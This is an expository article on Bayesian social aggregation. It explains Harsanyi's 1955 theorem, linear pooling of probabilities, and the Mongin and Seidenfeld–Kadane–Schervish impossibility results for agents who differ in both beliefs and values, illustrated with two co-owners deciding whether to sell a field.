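# Combining agents who disagree about both probabilities and values: the Pareto impossibility results and the ways around them

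## Beliefs, values and unanimity: the setting

Bayesian social aggregation, a topic in both decision theory and social choice theory, studies how to combine several agents, each with their own beliefs and values, into one agent that acts for all of them. Probabilities represent beliefs, and utilities represent values. The planner is whoever forms the group's preference from the members' preferences. The planner faces two demands that seem mild. The group should choose as a rational individual would, and it should follow its members wherever they all agree. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the planner can meet both demands when the members share their probabilities. In 1995, the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin proved that the demands generally conflict when members differ in both probabilities and utilities. Much of the work since then concerns which demand to relax.

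In the classic case the agents are citizens under one government, but they can also be experts on a panel, members of a household or firm, or parties to a contract. Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, imagines an insurer who asks a panel of experts to rank possible versions of a new policy and must combine their rankings into one. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, considers households, firms and governments, which economists routinely model as single rational agents without asking whether their members' attitudes can be combined into those of one such agent. A forum post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies the 1955 theorem to the goals of an AI that serves many people. (CEV, "coherent extrapolated volition", is a proposal that such an AI pursue what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) Even a single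 mind can be treated as a group whose parts disagree. The same mathematics applies in every case, but the reasons for respecting unanimity may differ, since citizens have a claim to be heard on what they want, whereas an insurer consults experts mainly for what they know.

### States, acts and expected utility

Suppose Ruth and Sam own a field together, and the county may build an irrigation canal. If they keep the field, it will become an orchard with the canal and stay pasture without it. A buyer has also offered them a fixed price that does not depend on the canal. The states are "canal" and "no canal", and the outcomes are orchard, pasture and sale. An act assigns an outcome to every state, so "keep" assigns orchard to "canal" and pasture to "no canal", and "sell" assigns sale to both.

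| | Probability of canal | Utility of orchard | Utility of pasture | Utility of sale | Expected utility of keeping | Expected utility of selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Sam | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The last two columns follow from the others. An agent with probabilities $p$ and utilities $u$ values an act $a$ at

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(a(s)),$$

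the sum over states of the agent's probability for the state times the utility of what the act yields there. For Ruth, keeping is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. For Sam it is worth 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. An agent who ranks acts by this sum maximizes subjective expected utility, or SEU.

The word "subjective" distinguishes an agent's own probabilities from those supplied with the problem. Economists speak of risk when the probabilities are supplied, as at a roulette table, and of uncertainty when they are not, as at a horse race (Mongin and Pivato 2018, *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*). John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, from the 1940s, covers risk. It takes the probabilities in each gamble as given and derives only the utilities. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory covers uncertainty. Savage assumed only that an agent ranks acts and that the ranking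 obeys certain axioms. For instance, the ranking must be complete and free of cycles, and where two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states must not affect which of the two the agent prefers (the "sure-thing principle").

Savage derived both the probabilities and the utilities from such a ranking. Only one probability, combined with utilities that attach to outcomes alone, reproduces the agent's preferences. The utility is unique "up to positive affine transformations", as Mongin (2015) puts it in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, so its unit and zero point are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. Ruth's utilities of 1, 0 and 0.6 could be replaced by 110, 10 and 70, but her probability of 0.8 could not be changed.

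Two states are, strictly, too few for Savage's axioms, which require that any event with positive probability can be split into smaller events of positive probability. For finite tables like this one, theorists usually reach the same conclusions with a framework that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963, in which acts can yield lotteries over outcomes as well as outcomes themselves.

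The uniqueness of the probability depends on the axiom of state-independence, which requires an agent's preference between two outcomes to be the same in every state that the agent considers possible. Without it, the table's numbers are not the only ones that fit Ruth's choices. Suppose her probability for the canal is 0.5, but everything matters more to her if the canal comes. The orchard is then worth 1.6 and a sale 0.96, while without the canal a sale is worth only 0.24 and the pasture 0. Keeping still comes to 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 and selling to 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.6. Every act has the same value as before, since only the product of probability and utility enters the sum, so nobody could tell from her choices which set of numbers is hers.

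State-independence is often a poor description of people. Mongin cites the standard counterexample from insurance, where the states are "the agent lives" and "the agent dies" and money is not worth the same in each. He also notes that even when an agent's preferences satisfy the axiom, representing them with one utility function for all states is to some extent question-begging, because functions rescaled state by state would fit equally well. So an agent's "true" probability is partly a convention. But without that convention we could not separate two agents' differences in belief from their differences in values, and nearly everything that follows depends on this separation.

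### What it means to respect unanimity

The demand that the group follow its members when they agree goes back to the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Applied to acts, before anyone knows the state, it is the ex ante Pareto principle, and it comes in several strengths:

- Pareto indifference: if every agent is indifferent between two acts, so is the group.
- Weak Pareto: if every agent strictly prefers one act to another, so does the group.
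- Strong Pareto: Pareto indifference holds and, in addition, if every agent finds the first act at least as good as the second and at least one strictly prefers it, the group strictly prefers it.

A planner who copied Ruth's preferences would satisfy weak Pareto, since whatever everybody prefers, Ruth prefers. Strong Pareto requires every agent to count for something, so the same planner would violate it as soon as Ruth was indifferent between two acts and Sam was not.

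In the table, both owners prefer keeping to selling, so under weak or strong Pareto the group must keep the field. The ex post Pareto principle is less demanding, because it binds the group only where the agents would rank outcomes the same way once the uncertainty is over. Ruth ranks the orchard above the sale and the sale above the pasture, and Sam has the reverse order. They disagree about every pair of outcomes, so the ex post principle allows the planner to sell. Mongin and Pivato point out that a planner can satisfy both the ex ante and ex post standards under risk, where all agents use the same probabilities, but not in general under uncertainty.

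One reason to accept the ex ante version comes from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), who in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* read it as an expression of ethical individualism, the view that the planner's judgment should depend only on how things look for the members, and not on any separate interest of the state or the culture. This view is attractive, but it does not by itself settle whether "how things look" should include the members' beliefs as well as their values.

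### Agents who share their beliefs

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) worked with risk, so all his agents use the same probabilities. If the agents and the planner all maximize expected utility, and Pareto indifference holds, then the planner's utility has to be a weighted sum of the agents' utilities plus a constant:

$$u_0 = a_1u_1 + a_2u_2 + \dots + a_nu_n + b.$$

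It is surprising that the formula adds the agents' utilities, because nobody assumed that the planner adds anything. One might expect that a planner could multiply the utilities or consider only the worst-off agent. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an argument for two people that needs almost no mathematics. Ann and Bob are to receive fruit, and both like bananas best and coconuts least. Each one's utility is set at 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Ann's utility for an apple is then the number $a$ such that she is indifferent between an apple for sure and a gamble that gives her a banana with probability $a$ and a coconut otherwise. Bob's utility for a strawberry, $s$, is defined in the same way. On the planner's scale, a banana for each is worth 1 and a coconut for each is worth 0. Let $x$ be the planner's utility when Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

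Two coin tosses show where the addition comes from. In the first, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Both tosses give Ann an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Ann and Bob are therefore indifferent between the tosses, and by Pareto indifference the planner must be too. The first toss is worth half of $x$ to the planner. The second is worth half of "apple for Ann alone" plus half of "strawberry for Bob alone". So $x$ is the sum of those two values.

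It remains to find the two values. When Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, he is indifferent, and the planner has to follow Ann, for whom an apple is as good as a chance $a$ of a banana. If the planner puts the value $w$ on "banana for Ann, coconut for Bob", then "apple for Ann alone" is worth $aw$. By the same reasoning the strawberry for Bob alone is worth $sv$, with $v$ the planner's value for giving only Bob a banana. Hence $x = aw + sv$, a weighted sum. (The argument assumes that one can combine any fruit for Ann with any fruit for Bob, which would not do for Ruth and Sam, who share one field. Other proofs manage without that assumption, at the price of some linear algebra and of weights that may not be unique.)

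The possible signs of the weights depend on the strength of the Pareto principle. Mongin notes that Pareto indifference alone allows the weights to be any real numbers, so a planner could even count an agent's gain as a loss. Strong Pareto makes every weight positive. Weak Pareto rules out negative weights if all the agents rank at least one pair of acts the same way.

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how large the weights should be. If Ruth and Sam both accept an engineer's estimate of 0.8 for the canal, keeping the field is worth 0.8 to Ruth and 0.2 to Sam, while selling it is worth 0.6 to Ruth and 0.5 to Sam. With equal weights the planner sells (0.55 against 0.5), but with twice as much weight on Ruth the planner keeps the field (0.6 against about 0.57). Equal weights are not neutral either, because utilities have no natural unit. Multiplying Sam's numbers by ten leaves his preferences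 unchanged but makes his utilities dominate Ruth's in an unweighted sum. The table puts everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 at worst to 1 at best, but that convention is a decision about how to compare people and cannot be inferred from their preferences. Philosophers have disagreed over whether the theorem presupposes such comparisons or yields them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with those who think it does neither, and the field example supports their view.

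Harsanyi saw the result as a defence of utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. The economist Amartya Sen objected that these utilities measure an agent's attitude to risk, which need not match the agent's welfare. If utility were the square root of well-being, for example, five units each for two people would give more total utility than ten units for one and none for the other, although the total well-being is equal. Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, note that Harsanyi proved his result for only one set of preferences at a time, so the weights might change whenever anybody's preferences do. Mongin (1994) removed this limitation with a version that covers many sets of preferences at once. The dispute about utilitarianism matters less for a group that only needs a coherent way to act, because it can use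 the weighted sum whatever the utilities measure, provided that its members share their probabilities.

### Agents who share their values

Agents often assign different probabilities to the same events. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) gives the example of wars or financial crises in 2060, for which it is unclear whether objective probabilities exist. In Savage's framework, rational agents may reasonably disagree about such events. In the simplest case, the agents want the same things and differ only in what they expect.

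The usual remedy is linear pooling, in which the planner takes a weighted arithmetic average of the agents' probabilities:

$$p_0(E) = w_1p_1(E) + w_2p_2(E) + \dots + w_np_n(E),$$

for every event $E$, where no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1. Suppose Sam comes round to Ruth's utilities but still puts the canal at 0.3. With equal weights the planner puts it at 0.55. Keeping beats selling only if the canal's probability exceeds 0.6, so the planner sells. And if Ruth and Sam had both been above 0.6, every average of their probabilities would have been above it too. This holds generally for agents with a common utility function, because the expected utility of an act under the pooled probability equals the same weighted average of the agents' own expected utilities. An act that all of them prefer therefore comes out ahead for the planner.

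The planner arguably has little choice in how to combine probabilities. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved that when probabilities are as finely divisible as Savage's, only affine rules (weighted sums plus a constant) respect a Pareto principle for probability judgments. The constant must be zero because an impossible event must keep probability zero.

Mongin himself doubted that a planner should respect unanimous probability judgments. He described an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, say one in ten. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, and neither sees what the other drew. A planner who has seen neither ball asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 0.1, since the number is even only if the other person also drew white, and someone who drew a black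 ball will answer 0.9. If both answer 0.1, any weighted average of their answers is also 0.1, yet the planner can work out that both balls were white and that the number is certainly even.

Linear pooling goes wrong in the urn example because the two people hold private evidence that they have not yet exchanged. If they hear each other's answers, each can make the planner's inference, both become certain, and averaging does no harm. The example therefore gives no reason to reject linear pooling for disagreements that remain after full discussion.

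### When both differ

In the table, Ruth and Sam differ in both beliefs and values. The natural proposal is to apply both remedies at once, using a weighted sum for the utilities and a weighted average for the probabilities. With equal weights, the planner gives the canal a probability of 0.55 and assigns utility 0.5 to the orchard, 0.5 to the pasture and 0.55 to the sale. Keeping the field is worth 0.5 whatever the county does, and selling it is worth 0.55, so the planner sells, even though both owners would rather keep it.

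Other weights would remove the conflict in this case. If Ruth's beliefs and values each get a weight of 0.8 and Sam's get 0.2, keeping the field is worth 0.62 and selling it 0.58, so the planner agrees with the owners again. But the ex ante Pareto principle covers every decision Ruth and Sam might face together, not just this one. Can any choice of weights, or any other rule that leaves the group an expected-utility maximizer, respect every preference they share without taking the group's beliefs or its values from only one of them?

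## Why two agents who differ in beliefs and values have no neutral compromise

No such rule exists for Ruth and Sam. When two agents have different probabilities, and neither one's utilities are a rescaled or reversed version of the other's, the only expected-utility maximizers that respect every strict preference they share are copies of one agent or the other. Mongin states the two-agent result in this form in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*.

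A single comparison rules out the most even-handed compromise. Suppose Sam gives the canal a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.3, which makes the figures symmetrical, and the owners can contract for any outcome whether or not the canal comes. For instance, they could drill a well to water an orchard without the canal. One contract gives them an orchard if the canal comes and pasture if it does not. A second contract swaps the two outcomes. Ruth values the first at 0.8 and the second at 0.2. Sam, who expects no canal and wants pasture, values them the same way.

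A group with its own probability and utilities can prefer the first contract only if it agrees with Ruth that the canal is more likely than not and that the orchard is better than the pasture, or agrees with Sam that the canal is less likely than not and that the pasture is better. If it averages their beliefs and gives the canal a probability of 0.5, it is indifferent between the contracts whatever its utilities, which violates weak Pareto.

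This holds even when both owners' probabilities are on the same side of 0.5. If Ruth gave the canal a probability of 0.8 and Sam gave it 0.7, they could bet on the event "the canal comes and a fair die shows four or less", to which Ruth would give about 0.53 and Sam about 0.47. Mongin points out that under Savage's axioms, any two agents with different probabilities fall on opposite sides of 0.5 for some event.

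A compromise that sides with Ruth on both questions without copying her can still override a preference both owners share. The earlier compromise, which gave her beliefs and values a weight of 0.8, now gives the canal a probability of 0.68 and assigns utilities of 0.8 to the orchard, 0.2 to the pasture and 0.58 to the sale. It values keeping the field at 0.608, so the group keeps it, as both owners want. Under a third contract, the field stays pasture if there is no canal, and if there is one, a fair coin toss determines whether it becomes an orchard or is sold. Ruth values this contract at 0.64 and an outright sale at 0.6, while Sam values them at 0.85 and 0.5. The group values the contract at only about 0.53, less than the 0.58 it assigns to the sale, so it sells against the wishes of both. A compromise closer to Ruth would agree with both owners about this contract, but would still go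 against them both on another, more finely chosen one.

### Unanimity makes the group add

An act $f$ has expected utility $V_1(f)$ to Ruth and $V_2(f)$ to Sam, each calculated with that owner's own probabilities, and value $V_0(f)$ to the group. Each act corresponds to a point on a graph, with its value to Ruth on the horizontal axis and its value to Sam on the vertical axis. If two acts share a point, both owners are indifferent between them, so Pareto indifference requires the two acts to have the same group value. The group's value for an act therefore depends only on its point.

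Next, let a fair coin decide between two acts. Everybody agrees about the coin, so the value of the gamble to Ruth lies halfway between the values of the two acts to her, and the same goes for Sam. It goes for the group as well, since the group also maximizes expected utility. On the graph paper, the gamble sits midway between the two points and its group value is midway between theirs. Biased coins cover the rest of the line between them. The group's value thus changes at a steady rate along every straight line, which means that it is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant:

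$$V_0(f) = a_1V_1(f) + a_2V_2(f) + b.$$

This is Harsanyi's theorem with acts in place of outcomes. It holds despite the disagreement about the canal because the proof requires agreement only about the coin. As before, weak or strong Pareto rules out negative weights for Ruth and Sam because they agree about some acts.

So far the group can give weight to both owners. The difficulty is finding a probability and utilities that could produce $V_0$.

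### What the sum requires in each state

Zero points of utility are arbitrary, so set everyone's utility for a sale to zero. Selling in every state is then worth nothing to anybody, which makes the constant $b$ zero too. Now take the act that yields some outcome $x$ in state $s$ and a sale in every other state. Only state $s$ contributes to its value, and the weighted sum becomes

$$p_0(s)\,u_0(x) = a_1p_1(s)\,u_1(x) + a_2p_2(s)\,u_2(x).$$

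This equation must hold for every state and every outcome. Its right-hand side gives the standard by which the group has to judge outcomes in state $s$. Ruth's utilities enter with the factor $a_1p_1(s)$ and Sam's with $a_2p_2(s)$, so each owner has more influence in the states to which that owner gave more probability. (For joint policies, the same factor will reappear as a "priority weight" that moves as evidence comes in.)

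The left-hand side leaves much less freedom. Under state-independence, the group has one utility function $u_0$, and only the multiplier $p_0(s)$ can change between states. The right-hand side must therefore mix $u_1$ and $u_2$ in the same proportions everywhere, which requires the ratio

$$a_1p_1(s) : a_2p_2(s)$$

to be the same in every state. If both weights are nonzero, then $p_1(s)$ must be a fixed multiple of $p_2(s)$. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so the multiple is 1 and the agents have identical beliefs. If their beliefs differ, one weight must be zero.

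To make the last step exact, Mongin first applies the weighted sum to acts with the same outcome in every state, which gives $u_0 = a_1u_1 + a_2u_2$. Substituting this into the equation for state $s$ and collecting terms yields

$$a_1\,[p_0(s) - p_1(s)]\,u_1(x) + a_2\,[p_0(s) - p_2(s)]\,u_2(x) = 0$$

for every outcome $x$. The argument now needs affine independence, which for two agents means that neither utility function is a multiple, positive or negative, of the other plus a constant. Given affine independence, the two terms cannot cancel across all the outcomes, so each must vanish separately. An agent with a nonzero weight must therefore have exactly the group's probabilities. When the agents' probabilities differ, only one of them can qualify, and the group's utilities are then that agent's too.

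Equal weights show the conflict in numbers. Put $a_1 = a_2 = 1$ and return to the utilities in the original table. With the canal, a sale contributes 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58 to the group's value. The other entries follow in the same way:

| | Orchard | Pasture | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canal | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.58 |
| No canal | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.52 |

The group prefers the orchard to the pasture if the canal comes and the reverse if it does not, although neither owner's tastes depend on the canal. No single utility function for outcomes could produce both preferences.

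State-independence is the only requirement that this group's preferences fail. They are complete and free of cycles, and they obey the sure-thing principle because the group's value for an act is still a sum over states. They also match Ruth's and Sam's preferences wherever the two agree. For example, both prefer keeping the field to selling it, and so does the group, which values keeping it at 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 and selling it at 0.58 + 0.52 = 1.1.

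No other pair of positive weights would help, as we can see by drawing the owners' utilities as arrows. With a sale at zero, Ruth's utilities are 0.4 for the orchard and −0.6 for the pasture, and Sam's are −0.5 and 0.5. Each pair gives an arrow whose direction represents that owner's preferences. Each owner has one arrow per state, scaled by the probability the owner assigns to that state. Ruth's two arrows point the same way, but the one for the canal is four times as long. Sam's two arrows also point the same way, but the one for no canal is longer. The sum of the two owners' arrows in a state represents the group's preferences there. This sum lies nearer to Ruth's direction with the canal and nearer to Sam's without it. Changing $a_1$ and $a_2$ stretches or shrinks one owner's arrows in both states at once, which tilts both sums but cannot make them parallel unless one owner's arrows shrink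 to nothing.

### When both agents can count

The formula also confirms that the two familiar remedies work when the agents disagree about only one thing. If they share the probabilities $p$, the right-hand side is

$$p(s)\,[a_1u_1(x) + a_2u_2(x)],$$

so the mix of utilities is the same in every state, and the group can have the shared probabilities and a weighted sum of the utilities. If they share the utilities $u$, the right-hand side is

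$$[a_1p_1(s) + a_2p_2(s)]\,u(x).$$

Here the ratio $a_1p_1(s) : a_2p_2(s)$ varies from state to state, but this causes no problem because both agents' arrows point in the same direction, and so does any sum of them. Dividing the bracket by $a_1 + a_2$ gives the group's probability, a method called linear pooling.

The example needs a third outcome because the group can satisfy state-independence with positive weight on both agents when their utilities are exactly opposed. With only two outcomes, any two agents who are not indifferent have either the same utilities or opposite ones, up to scale. Suppose the sale falls through, so that only the orchard and the pasture remain, and give Ruth five times Sam's weight. The orchard then leads the pasture by 5 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 3.8 with the canal and by 5 × 0.2 − 0.8 = 0.2 without it. The group prefers the orchard in both states, so state-independence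 holds. But the group behaves as if the probability of the canal were 3.8/4 = 0.95, which is higher than even Ruth's. Sam's weight only makes the group care less about the orchard in the state he expects. With equal weights, the orchard's lead would be 0.6 with the canal and −0.6 without it, so state-independence would fail. For Ruth to prevail in both states, her weight must be more than four times Sam's, because he gives "no canal" four times the probability that she does. If their beliefs were closer, a smaller advantage would be enough. Whenever state-independence holds in this two-outcome case, the group ranks the outcomes exactly as one agent does and opposite to the other, so the result is not a neutral compromise.

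Outside these special cases, weak Pareto allows only a group that copies Ruth or one that copies Sam. Pareto indifference alone also allows a group that shares one agent's probabilities but reverses that agent's utilities. Mongin calls such an agent an "inverse" dictator.

No group preference satisfies strong Pareto, not even one that copies a single agent's preferences. For example, Ruth is indifferent between a sale and a lottery that gives an orchard with probability 0.6 and pasture otherwise, while Sam values the sale at 0.5 and the lottery at 0.4. Strong Pareto therefore requires the group to prefer the sale, but a group that copies Ruth is indifferent.

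### Dick and Jane

Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish published the two-agent result in 1989, in *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers*. In *Pareto unanimity and consensus* (1997), the philosopher Isaac Levi describes their agents, Dick and Jane, as two people who want to reach a consensus about what to do. The consensus must preserve every comparison between options on which they already agree. The options are "horse lotteries", the kind of act that Anscombe and Aumann used. An uncertain horse race determines which lottery the holder receives, and that lottery awards prizes with known chances. Two states are enough for the argument, so it does not rely on Savage's finely divisible events.

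If Dick and Jane share their probabilities, every weighted average of their utilities gives an acceptable compromise, and these compromises range continuously from Dick's preferences to Jane's. The same is true of averages of their probabilities if they share their utilities. But Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish found that when Dick and Jane differ in both, the only acceptable compromises are "autocratic", meaning that they adopt Dick's preferences or Jane's outright.

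The theorem excludes every compromise however small the disagreement is. It applies whether Dick and Jane give one of the horses probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51 or 0.1 and 0.9. The result may be less damaging in practice than this sounds. When the probabilities are nearly equal, a group that averages the beliefs and takes a weighted sum of the utilities gives every act almost the same value as the weighted sum of the agents' own expected utilities. It can therefore overrule a preference Dick and Jane share only when both stand to lose very little. The theorem counts any violation of unanimity as a failure, whatever its size, but a planner whose experts have partly reconciled their views might reasonably accept violations this small. Ruth and Sam are in a worse position, since equal weights made their group sell a field that both clearly wanted to keep.

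The conflict comes from requiring state-independent utilities, so it can be avoided by letting utilities vary with the state. Mongin confirms that the weighted sum is then always available. We get the group's utility for an outcome in a given state by dividing its table entry by whatever probability we choose for that state. As with Ruth's choices earlier, the ranking of acts then no longer reveals the probabilities, which is a serious drawback for a group that was supposed to combine its members' beliefs.

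*Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1991) therefore examines utilities that may depend on the state but are still "identifiable", meaning that something beyond the agent's choices among acts separates them from the probabilities. It finds that two agents have a compromise only under very restrictive conditions. Mongin derives a closely related theorem. Under weak Pareto, for each state, either the group gives the state the same probability as one of the agents does, or both agents and the group have the same utilities in that state, up to scale and zero point.

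### Levi's reply

The proof needs a pair of acts, like the first two contracts, that the agents rank the same way for opposite reasons. Mongin remarks that if the Pareto principle did not cover such pairs, the proof would fail and there would be compromises that copy neither agent. He counts Levi among the writers who would restrict the principle instead of giving it up.

In his reply to Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish, which first appeared in 1990, Levi argues that the parties should look for a consensus in their beliefs and in their values before asking what unanimity requires. He had already argued that a rational agent need not settle on one probability or one utility function, and can instead hold a set of "permissible" ones while the question is open. Such a set should be convex, which means that it contains every weighted average of its members. Levi points out that the Pareto principle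 leads to exactly such a set when the parties share only their beliefs or only their values. If Dick and Jane share beliefs, for instance, the permissible utilities are all the weighted averages of his and hers.

The two sides disagree about the case where Dick and Jane differ in both probabilities and utilities. Levi's "cross product rule" combines every permissible probability with every permissible utility. For Ruth and Sam, this includes combinations that neither of them holds, such as Ruth's probabilities with Sam's utilities. On that combination, keeping the field is worth 0.2 and selling it is worth 0.5. Sam's probabilities with Ruth's utilities also favour the sale, by 0.6 to 0.2. The owners' shared preference for keeping the field therefore does not bind a group that is still undecided about both the canal and the merits of orchards. It would bind the group if every combination supported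 it.

This way of thinking is natural if a group is itself an agent with its own questions to settle. Levi (1982), in *Conflict and Social Agency*, had already criticized the widespread reluctance to see groups this way. He noted that economists with no sympathy for a "group mind" still treat families as maximizing consumers. An individual torn between two theories about the canal and two views about farming has no reason to consider only the pairings that Ruth and Sam hold.

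But Ruth and Sam are two people, not one undecided person, and each has considered the whole choice and judges that keeping the field would be better. They might fairly ask why a mixed combination of beliefs and values that neither of them accepts should count against keeping it. In a 1999 article, Levi traced his dispute with his critics to the question of how far belief and value are separable. If they are fully separable, the group can suspend judgment about each separately, and the mixed combinations are legitimate. But if an agent's beliefs and values make sense only together, as parts of one pattern of preference, the mixed combinations are artefacts and the shared preference for keeping the field stands.

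## How far the impossibility reaches, and which assumption can give way

The central question in Levi's dispute with his critics was whether beliefs and values are separable. Ten years before the paper on Dick and Jane, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved a theorem that assumes they are. They wanted a rule that would work whatever beliefs and values the group's members had. The group's probabilities would depend only on the members' probabilities, and its utilities only on the members' utilities. If all the members had the same probabilities, the group would adopt them. The rule would also never choose an act when every member preferred another available one. They proved that a rule can meet all these conditions only if it takes the group's probabilities from a single member, whatever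 the others believe.

Much of the trouble comes from calculating the group's probabilities and utilities separately. Suppose Sam returns to his original probability of 0.3 for the canal and shares Ruth's utilities. Averaging his 0.3 with Ruth's 0.8 to get 0.55 would then satisfy the Pareto condition. But the rule may not use anyone's utilities to compute the group's probability, so it must also give 0.55 when Ruth and Sam disagree about orchards and pasture. The two-agent proof allows only 0.8 or 0.3 in that case. The rule must therefore use either Ruth's probability or Sam's, even when they want the same things.

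A more flexible rule could average beliefs when the members share their values and do something else when they do not. Mongin's theorem in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* tightly restricts even such a rule, because it does not assume that the group calculates its beliefs and values separately. For one fixed set of agents whose preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, Mongin asked whether any group preference that also satisfies them, even one tailored to those agents, could respect their unanimity. His conclusion is narrower than Hylland and Zeckhauser's, in which the same person is dictator in every case. Mongin's theorem would allow a group to copy Ruth on one occasion and Sam on another, and to average their beliefs whenever they agree about values.

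### Three agents or more

For more than two agents, Mongin needs a stronger notion of disagreement. Affine independence now means that no agent's utility function is a weighted combination of the others' plus a constant, and the same definition applies to probabilities. The equation from the two-agent proof becomes

$$\sum_i a_i\,[p_0(s) - p_i(s)]\,u_i(x) = 0$$

for every state $s$ and outcome $x$. As before, if the utilities are affinely independent, every agent with a nonzero weight has exactly the group's probabilities. Mongin calls such an agent a probability dictator. If the probabilities are affinely independent, similar algebra shows that every agent with a nonzero weight has the group's utilities, up to scale, or the exact reverse of them. That agent is a utility dictator or an inverse one.

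| The group satisfies | Utilities affinely independent | Probabilities affinely independent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | Probability dictator | Utility dictator, possibly inverse | Group copies one agent, possibly with utilities reversed |
| Weak Pareto | Probability dictator | Utility dictator | Group copies one agent |
| Strong Pareto | Impossible unless all share their probabilities | Impossible unless all share their utilities, up to scale and sign | Impossible |

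The last row follows from the others, because strong Pareto gives every agent a positive weight, and then everybody has to match the group.

Mongin shows that utilities are affinely independent exactly when, for each agent, there is a pair of lotteries between which that agent has a preference and all the others are indifferent. Sam is indifferent between a sale and an even chance of orchard or pasture, while Ruth prefers the sale (0.6 against 0.5). Ruth is indifferent between a sale and a 0.6 chance of the orchard with pasture otherwise, while Sam prefers the sale (0.5 against 0.4). Averaging these two lotteries gives a 0.55 chance of the orchard, and both owners prefer a sale to that. The same construction works for any number of agents, so people whose values are this diverse always share some strict preference. Mongin calls this consequence "rather curious", and it matters because weak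 Pareto only constrains a group whose members all strictly prefer one option to another.

The earlier case of exactly opposed utilities shows what changes when one kind of independence fails. Because the owners' probabilities still differed, the group had to adopt one owner's utilities. But neither owner was a probability dictator, since the group's probability for the canal matched neither owner's. The group also satisfied strong Pareto, because both owners had positive weight.

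With three agents, the group need not take either its beliefs or its values from any one of them. Suppose Tess, who rents the field, also has a say. Her utilities lie halfway between Ruth's and Sam's (0.5 for the orchard, 0.5 for the pasture and 0.55 for a sale), and she gives the canal a probability of 0.1. Give Ruth's expected utility a weight of 1, Sam's a weight of 7 and Tess's a weight of 10. Since Tess's utilities are half Ruth's and half Sam's, we can split her weight between them:

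| | Factor on Ruth's utilities | Factor on Sam's utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Canal | 1 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.3 | 7 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.1 = 2.6 |
| No canal | 1 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.9 = 4.7 | 7 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.9 = 9.4 |

Sam's utilities count for twice as much as Ruth's in both states, so a single utility function is enough and state-independence holds. The factors for the canal make up 3.9 of a total of 18, so the group's probability for it is about 0.22. None of the three has that probability or those utilities. All three count, and the group maximizes expected utility and satisfies strong Pareto. (It keeps the field, at 0.59 against 0.53 for a sale, over Tess's objection.)

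The compromise works only because the example is so small. Three agents' probabilities are always affinely dependent if there are just two states, and their utilities are always affinely dependent if there are just three outcomes. If we add a fourth outcome, say a solar farm, and Tess's utility for it is not exactly halfway between the owners' utilities, the three agents' utilities become independent. The group must then take its beliefs from one agent, and since all three have different beliefs, the other two get no weight. Mongin concedes that the independence conditions for three or more agents are more technical and harder to interpret than those for two. A large group that chooses among a few outcomes will often violate one of these conditions. But affine dependence does not guarantee a compromise, since the weights that solve the equations may be negative.

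### Letting the group's values vary with the state

In the general case, a planner who wants every agent to count has to give up one of the assumptions. Letting the group's utilities depend on the state preserves the weighted sum for any number of agents, but it leaves the group's probability undetermined, as in the two-agent case. Mongin thought this an empty victory because "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox."

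Mongin therefore tested state-dependent utilities under a stricter condition, which gives the agents and the group definite probabilities. Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind had proposed a way to find these probabilities. Besides observing what Ruth actually prefers, we ask what she would prefer if the canal had a stipulated probability, say 0.5. Since we know the probability behind these answers, we can infer her utilities in each state from them, and then infer her actual probability from her actual preferences. Mongin admits the method has a weakness, since agents might be unable to make sense of a question about what they would prefer if they held beliefs other than their own.

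The group now has to respect unanimity in the hypothetical answers as well as the actual ones, and this brings the conflict back. If the canal had a probability of 0.5, Ruth and Sam would both be indifferent between keeping the field and a contract that swaps its two outcomes. The group would have to be indifferent too. But consider the group that adds the owners' actual expected utilities with equal weights:

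| | Orchard | Pasture | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canal | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.63 |
| No canal | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.47 |
| Same outcome in both states | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

This group prefers the orchard with the canal and the pasture without it. Dividing each row by a probability does not change either preference. So whatever probability the group adopts, it would prefer keeping the field to the swap even under the stipulated 0.5, where both owners are indifferent. More generally, the hypothetical answers require the same ratio of Ruth's influence to Sam's in every state, while the actual preferences require a ratio that varies with their probabilities.

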